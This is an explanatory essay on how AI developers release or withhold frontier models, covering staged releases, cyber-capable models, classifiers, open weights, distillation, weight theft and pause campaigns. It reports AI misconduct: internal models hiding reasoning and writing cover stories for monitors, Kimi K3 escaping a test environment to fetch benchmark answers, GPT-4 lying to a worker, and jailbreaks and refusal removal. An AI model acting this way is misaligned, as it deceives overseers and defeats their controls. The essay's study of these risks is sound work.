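|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. Text from the full model was only slightly more convincing than text from the August version, which anyone could already use. OpenAI took this as a reason to publish the full model.

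Between releases, OpenAI tracked efforts to match GPT-2. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, describes how the company monitored online forums for misuse and sorted potential misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist or anarchist propaganda.

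OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. If 1 article in 100 is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, then out of 10,000 articles it catches 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones. More than four in five of its flags are therefore wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch nearly all the machine-written articles and wrongly flag only about 10 human-written ones.

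OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model in November. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers had called the original decision to withhold it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The outcome did not clearly show who was right, since GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have helped a little. Releasing larger versions in stages was sensible either way, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, and OpenAI could have stopped at 355 or 774 million parameters if something had gone wrong.

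### Claude Mythos Preview and a head start for defenders

Seven years later, the evidence of danger was much stronger. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Earlier Claude models were good at finding vulnerabilities but bad at writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with the older Opus 4.6 on vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla has since fixed. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

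They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash each could cause on a scale of 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 got past level 2 only once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. Copies of the model worked on different files, starting with those most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy checked the reports. One of the flaws they found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. OpenBSD compares two positions in a stream of network data by subtracting one from the other. If an attacker sends a position about 2^31 away from the real ones, the subtraction overflows, and the system treats the position as both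 before a gap in the data and beyond everything acknowledged so far. It then writes to an invalid memory address and crashes. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do any of this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers' models would probably gain it too. People also needed little skill to use it. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building exploits as a main reason why the company did not release it generally.

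Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes who got access instead of the public. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Participants were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements.

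Withholding the model was meant to give defenders time to work before someone else built a similar one and released it without safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that this would happen in 6 to 12 months, and reported that partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. A public model of the same class came out after 63 days, when many of the flaws were probably still unpatched.

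### The same model with classifiers in front

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards robust enough. The company had been working on them for months, so the first statement may just have been cautious, but a week is a short time for its assessment to change that much.

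Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to train another model on Claude's outputs (distillation), the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user is told. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, because an attacker can spread a harmful task over many innocent-looking requests.

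Testers tried to get round the classifiers before the launch. In over 1,000 hours of testing, a public bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic conceded that preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

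The classifiers trigger in just under 5% of sessions, and the arithmetic is similar to that for the GPT-2 detector. If they trigger in 50 of 1,000 sessions and one of those 50 is malicious, they inconvenience 49 harmless users. Anthropic can tolerate this because a false alarm only gives the user a somewhat worse answer.

None of this changes the model's values. Anthropic's automated tests found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, about the same as in Opus 4.8, and the company expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model is the same. The classifiers protect the public from some users of the model, but they would do little if the model itself behaved badly on an ordinary programming task.

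### What each grade of access can prevent

The most restrictive grade is internal use only. Without access, outsiders cannot misuse the model and competitors cannot distil it. However, thieves can still try to steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and the model itself can do damage on the company's own systems. Outsiders also cannot benefit from the model or find its faults.

When a company limits access to vetted partners, as in Project Glasswing, it picks each organisation and can revoke its access. This keeps out anonymous criminals, but a dishonest employee at a partner or a hacker who gets into a partner's account could still misuse the model, and that risk grows with the list. The list is also always too short to cover everyone who needs access. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the best tools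 for defence.

Companies use identity checks to try to reach more legitimate users. Since October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for one of three levels of access, with classifiers that block less. A separate programme covers life scientists. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted use of its hacking-capable models for vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). These checks let a company match permissions to a job, so a biologist can get help with viruses but not with breaking into networks. Knowing who a customer is gives only weak evidence of what they will do, so the company still has to monitor use.

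Releasing a model publicly with classifiers gives everyone access but relies on automated screening of each request. The classifiers can stop most casual misuse in the fields they cover. They are less effective where helpful and harmful requests look alike. This often happens in security, because a person who asks a model to fix a program's flaws also learns what they are.

In all four grades, the weights stay on servers that the company controls or rents, so it can reverse its decision. OpenAI gave up that option when it published GPT-2 in full, as does any developer of an open-weight model.

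A model's grade is also becoming a less reliable guide to its capability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on a test of hacking scenarios, while Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's ordinary range, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, and it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use with the safeguards on. In practice, Anthropic now withholds certain uses of its public models more than it withholds separate models.

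### The government steps in

In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations. It cited national security and doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve everyone, including the government. The larger expansion in June followed weeks of work with officials. In May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and renegotiated older deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports.

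Three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to take it off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

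The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, that other public models could find them too, and that the same standard would halt nearly every frontier release. This is Anthropic's account alone, but if it is roughly right, the government withdrew a product from a very large number of people over a narrow weakness. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduces, and the company began restoring access the next day.

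The episode shows that a government can recall a hosted model within hours. It also explains why AI companies wanted clearer rules. President Trump had ordered officials in June to write a framework for reviewing frontier models, and on 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to it at the White House, Fortune (2026) reports. Participation is voluntary. The administration decided not to publish the framework, and only companies that may take part know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which models qualify, or whether reviewers look for misaligned behaviour as well as dangerous skills.

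TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review applies only to closed models. This seems backwards for safety, because a developer can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in June, while a review before release would be the last chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model.

Critics disagree about whether the framework is too strong or too weak. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. The events of June give that charge some weight, since any company that declines a review knows what the government can do to it. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting, like that for cars and medicines, and considers the testing centre's $15 million budget too small to assess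 models systematically. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later voluntarily paused general releases while it improved its misuse classifiers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on such decisions, including how developers build and test safeguards and whether they are willing, or required, to withhold a model. A voluntary pause can be quicker and better informed than a government order, but it lasts only as long as the company wants.

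### Models that never leave the company

Amodei wrote in June that biological risks may soon follow the hacking risks of Mythos Preview, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. Restricting access works much better against misuse than against AI acting on its own, because a company can refuse to serve a bioterrorist but is still exposed to any model it uses itself.

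By November this was an active dispute. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Mills reports that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and few compared with the two workforces, so the report is better evidence that the worry is serious than of how many employees share it.

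One proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell only narrower products based on them, for example in science or mathematics. Fewer people would then be able to misuse the models, nobody could distil them through a public service, and a company can monitor its own staff more closely than millions of outside users.

But companies still use the models they withhold, and these models may have access to code and computers that no customer could reach. Withholding models has not stopped them from doing damage outside the companies that built them. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased AI, and OpenAI has since described how autonomous agents coordinated during that incident.

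A misaligned model could also affect its successors. The internal models are getting much better at AI research, and a company that uses one to write training code, produce training data or judge test results trusts it with the next model's values. A model that hides its reasoning from monitors could leave faults in that work that people would have trouble finding. The public might later receive a product based on the successor without ever having access to the model that helped make it.

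Keeping models internal also removes some outside checks. Bounty hunters and a British government institute tested Fable 5's safeguards because Anthropic wanted to release it. The White House review reportedly also takes place before release, so a model that a company never releases might never go through it. A developer that wants to sell a model also has a commercial reason to make it safe enough to sell. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview led to better safeguards within months, though these were mostly filters against misuse, not improvements to the model's values. The company would have less reason to build even these safeguards if it could get most of the benefit by using the model internally.

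Some of the people Mills spoke to think the control problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson largely accepted the objection to internal-only models, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how its own staff use the models. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining one recent model to allow for more security, which restricted the model's development as well as its supply.

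## Models anyone can download or copy

When a company withholds a model, other people can still get much the same abilities if someone steals its weights, if a rival trains a model on its answers (distillation), or if a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model. The company can make theft and distillation harder, but it can't control whether a rival publishes, so withholding a model can work only until rivals catch up.

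People often call open-weight models "open source", but *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) keeps that term for models whose developers also release the training data and code. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models).

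### Why nobody can recall published weights

Model weights are files, and people can copy them like any other files. In July 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Forkast puts the download at 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Weights are also hard to contain when a developer restricts access to them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online about a week later. Running a large model is harder than storing it, since K3 needs about ten H200 chips just to hold its weights in memory, but people can rent that much hardware by the hour.

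The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, improve its filters, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up all of these options. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, mainly its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

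Refusing is learned behaviour, and more training can undo it. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, using a tiny fraction of the compute used to build it. People can also edit the model's internals to suppress refusals without retraining it. Either way, the model still contains the knowledge it was trained to withhold. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that existing methods for protecting such safeguards rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of retraining meant to remove them.

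Open-weight models often have few safeguards to remove. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that this Chinese open-weight model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working exploits. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

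Faults in a model's alignment are just as permanent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train its next model not to do this, but it cannot fix the copies of K3 that people already have.

### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about two months to ten, partly because researchers measure the lag in different ways. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of a model with that score became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which allows comparisons over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi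 K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag was also short in 2024, at 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. Because the scores are uncertain, it resampled the test results many times and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open models, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

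Government testers tend to find longer lags. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General | 175 days at release |
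| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, deliberately or not, but they can't tune it for questions they have never seen. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public test of graduate-level science, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. *How far behind are open models?* compares seventeen benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The shortest estimates therefore probably understate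 the lag in general ability.

AISI puts open-weight models' lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag of the later GLM-5.3 near the top of the 4-to-7-month range. Chinese developers have stayed this close despite limits on the chips they can buy.

All these estimates count from the date the public could first use a closed model. If a company keeps a model internal for three months before release, its lead is three months longer than these estimates show, though outsiders cannot see how far ahead it is.

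Falling prices also spread a capability to more people, so a high price can keep a dangerous ability out of most people's reach only for a short time. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 in computing today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

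### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to publish a strong model, K3.1 Pro, without publishing all of its hacking ability. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training after the pretraining stage, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. As this training grew, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's explanation that security material was scattered through the general training data and that some of the reinforcement learning tasks involved security. Before the open release, Moonshot removed security-related material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

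It then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
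| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 points, and removing the data lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of that gain. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that solves four in five of these tasks is still very capable at hacking. It now scores below DeepSeek's model, which is also open, so on this test Moonshot gave attackers nothing better than they could already download. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the comparison, which developers rarely do.

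Moonshot's stated aim was not to push the absolute frontier of hacking ability with open weights, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Closed models set that frontier, so a developer can follow this rule and still give everyone much more powerful tools. Tests by AISI suggest that this happened. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports results on three simulated company networks and calls Kimi the first open-weight model to reach this level. Martin (2026) gives the details in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Kimi completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. These are too few attempts to show which model is better. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder network, where Mythos 5 narrowly failed, and neither got through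 the hardest one. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Kimi refused nothing, and the testers did not have to modify it.

The simulated networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that Kimi could break into a well-protected company. But they are some evidence of how long withholding a model works. In June, Anthropic expected a comparable model without safeguards to appear within 6 to 12 months. It took about five months, if AISI's tests are a fair guide.

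The speed of the improvement is also worrying. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that K3 could not take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Three months later, further training had turned the same base model into K3.1 Pro. K3's weights were public by then, so another group with enough computing power could have attempted something similar without removing any data. Testing a model on the day of its release therefore gives only a lower limit on what people may eventually do with its weights.

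### Removing dangerous knowledge before pretraining

Filtering worked much better in a controlled experiment. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on ordinary data. For others, the researchers first removed documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. A filter flagged documents that contained suspicious terms. For some of the filtered models, a small language model then classified the flagged documents to determine which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

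The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. Retraining quickly reduces a model's refusals because the model still contains the dangerous knowledge, but an attacker has to find the knowledge that a filtered model lacks and teach it.

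The experiment has clear limits. Its training runs used less than a thousandth of the compute that went into Llama 3.1 405B, and its tests mostly measured knowledge rather than performance on long tasks. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

Moonshot's results were weaker, probably in part because it started from K3, which had already finished pretraining and retained whatever it had learned about hacking. Another likely reason is that hacking may be harder to filter out than biology. A recipe for a pathogen contains specific facts that a model cannot easily work out. Much of hacking, however, is careful reasoning about code, and a model that learns to fix programs learns most of what it needs to break them, as Mythos Preview did. Filtering therefore looks more promising for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.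 Neither case is much evidence about values, because removing a model's knowledge of pathogens does not make it more honest.

### The case for open weights

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not have changed the model during the test or withdrawn access if it disliked the results. Some alignment research needs the weights because it studies a model's internal activity. AISI uses open models for some of its safety work. However, outsiders cannot fully examine a model without its training data.

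Open models can also cost less to use. AISI paid about $85 to run a long hacking test on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that the same test would cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a phone, even where there is no signal. Large companies have little commercial reason to serve either group.

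The argument about power matters most for alignment. Open weights weaken a few companies' control over frontier models. When the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's customers lost access within hours. Someone who had downloaded a comparable open model could have kept using it. People outside the United States therefore have a good reason to want open weights. But very few of them could afford to train such a model, so they would still depend on a handful of developers for the next one.

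Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, since more organisations can check their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. This is plausible, but an open release gives attackers the same tool on the same day, whereas Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start.

### Evidence of misuse

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and the agency thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

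This is evidence that criminals use open models, but it is weaker evidence that closing those models would stop them, because some attackers were already buying access to models on the black market. The rise also began before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, so that model cannot have started it.

A more specific danger is that these models may help attackers exploit software flaws before users get the fix. Open-source projects often publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work out the flaw from that code. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in an October test, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by shipping updates sooner, whether or not anyone restricts the model.

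Governments have mostly not restricted open weights. The US government debated a ban in the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover model weights, China could restrict Chinese open models before the US does.

### Distillation and how companies try to stop it

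To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. This can teach the second model what the first needed long, expensive training to discover. DeepSeek openly demonstrated this with its own R1 model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. That model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a Qwen model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

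Distilling a rival's model without permission is cheap by the industry's standards. Buying 800,000 answers that average 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total, would cost $500,000 even at the $125 per million tokens that Anthropic charged its partners for Mythos Preview. Distillation is also hard to detect. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. With 800,000 questions spread over that many accounts, each would ask only about 33, so a single account would look like an ordinary customer.

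Companies therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or similar questions sent at the same time. Anthropic's 30-day record of traffic makes these patterns easier to find. Identity checks make it more expensive to open thousands of accounts. When Fable 5's classifiers catch a rival, the rival gets only a weaker model's answers. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models since 2024, partly because step-by-step reasoning is especially good material for training competing models. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached an answer. None of these measures does much to stop a reseller who buys access under a real name and passes it on.

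Forkast reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, so any distillation from it could have affected only the last part of K3's training.

The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. Fable's filters block answers about hacking, so a model distilled from Fable would have had few such answers in its training data. If this is right, the filters kept some dangerous abilities from a rival as well as from ordinary users. But Moonshot's further training later brought K3.1 Pro roughly level with June's Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, though it remained behind the best closed models.

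### Stealing the weights

Theft gives the thief the model itself, with no lag and no filters. It is also the only one of these routes that could give an outsider a model its developer has never let anyone else use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack, from bribing employees to breaking into the building.

Large weight files take longer to steal, which helps the defender a little. Copying Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about three hours. Limiting the servers that hold the weights to sending one megabyte a second would stretch that to 16 days, giving the security team time to notice. The servers could still do useful work under this limit, because a thousand-word answer is only about 6 kilobytes. Anthropic described controls of this kind in *Activating AI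 Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They would also slow down a misaligned model that tried to send out a copy of itself, but they do not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

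## Calls to halt development, from the 2023 open letter to a bill in Congress

Keeping a finished model away from outsiders is difficult, and it does little about the risks inside the company that built it. Some campaigners therefore want developers to stop before they train the next one. They first asked companies to stop voluntarily, then called for a ban, and in September 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would impose one. No government has yet enacted such a halt.

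### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Other AI work could continue. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check.

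More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Very few of them could have stopped a frontier training run themselves, though Musk was or soon would be an exception, since he announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

No laboratory paused. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. No released model clearly surpassed GPT-4 for about a year, so most users might not have noticed a six-month pause. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their training in 2026, but for other reasons.

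The request would have been hard to carry out even for developers willing to comply. Nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. The institute suggested using the amount of compute in a training run as a substitute measure.

A six-month pause would also have delayed later models by less than six months. Training compute was doubling about every six months, so companies that kept buying chips during the pause could have started a run afterward that was twice as large as the one they had put off. They would still have lost what they would have learned from training the model they skipped.

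Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about misaligned AI for more than twenty years, thought its demands were far too modest, because solving alignment might take decades. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI's social harms, and others objected that it promoted science-fiction scenarios over the damage AI was already doing. Bill Gates did not see what a pause by one group would achieve. The letter got attention from governments, and in November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the letter, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already causing alarm.

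### Was there anything to learn in 2023?

Dario Amodei now wants to slow AI development, but he still thinks the early calls for a pause made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the question was always what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more useful to study, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

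The objection has some force against a pause for alignment research alone, because studying how a model hides its intentions requires a model that can hide them. But Amodei probably understates how much researchers could learn from older models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which came out before the letter, describes a test in which the model needed a human worker to solve a captcha for it. When the worker asked if it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers had set up much of the exercise, but this was already a kind of deception worth studying. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI in 2022 on models weaker than GPT-4. The comparison with bacteria also weakens the objection a little, because biologists learned much of what they know about genes by studying bacteria.

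People who wanted the pause also wanted time to build institutions. The letter mostly proposed audits, regulators with the power to act, a way to track large amounts of computing power, and public money for safety research. These take years to build and don't require a deceptive model to practise on. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he had to propose outside evaluators and common safety standards as new measures. A government that had started on them in 2023 might have had them ready.

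Supporters can also point out that nobody knew in 2023 when models would become dangerous. Anyone who waits to pause until the models are useful to study has to hope there will be enough time to learn from them before they become dangerous. Amodei himself fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, so by his own account that time may be short. However, this is an argument for being able to stop at short notice, and a six-month pause in 2023 would have helped only if people had used it to build that ability.

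### From a pause to a prohibition

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the protest group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. It wants a pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, overseen by an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Under its proposal, developers could train such a system only if they could guarantee its safety, and could release it only if it had no dangerous capabilities. PauseAI held its first protest, a small one, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, its members demonstrated in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul.

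PauseAI wants development to stay paused until developers can prove it is safe, while the 2023 open letter only set a minimum length of six months. A developer that waited six months and learned nothing would have met the letter's main request but not PauseAI's. Nobody can guarantee the safety of a current frontier model, so in practice PauseAI's pause might last a very long time, and some of its members would be content with that.

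In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a statement of about thirty words. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The statement had more than 800 signatures when it was published and later passed 100,000. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. The list also included people with very different views, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

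The statement was short, which made it easier for so many people to sign, but it left most of the hard questions open. It did not explain how anyone would establish a scientific consensus or who would measure public support. It also did not define where superintelligence begins, and a developer cannot know for sure before a training run whether the result will cross that line. The 2023 signatories had at least set their threshold by naming a model that everyone could use.

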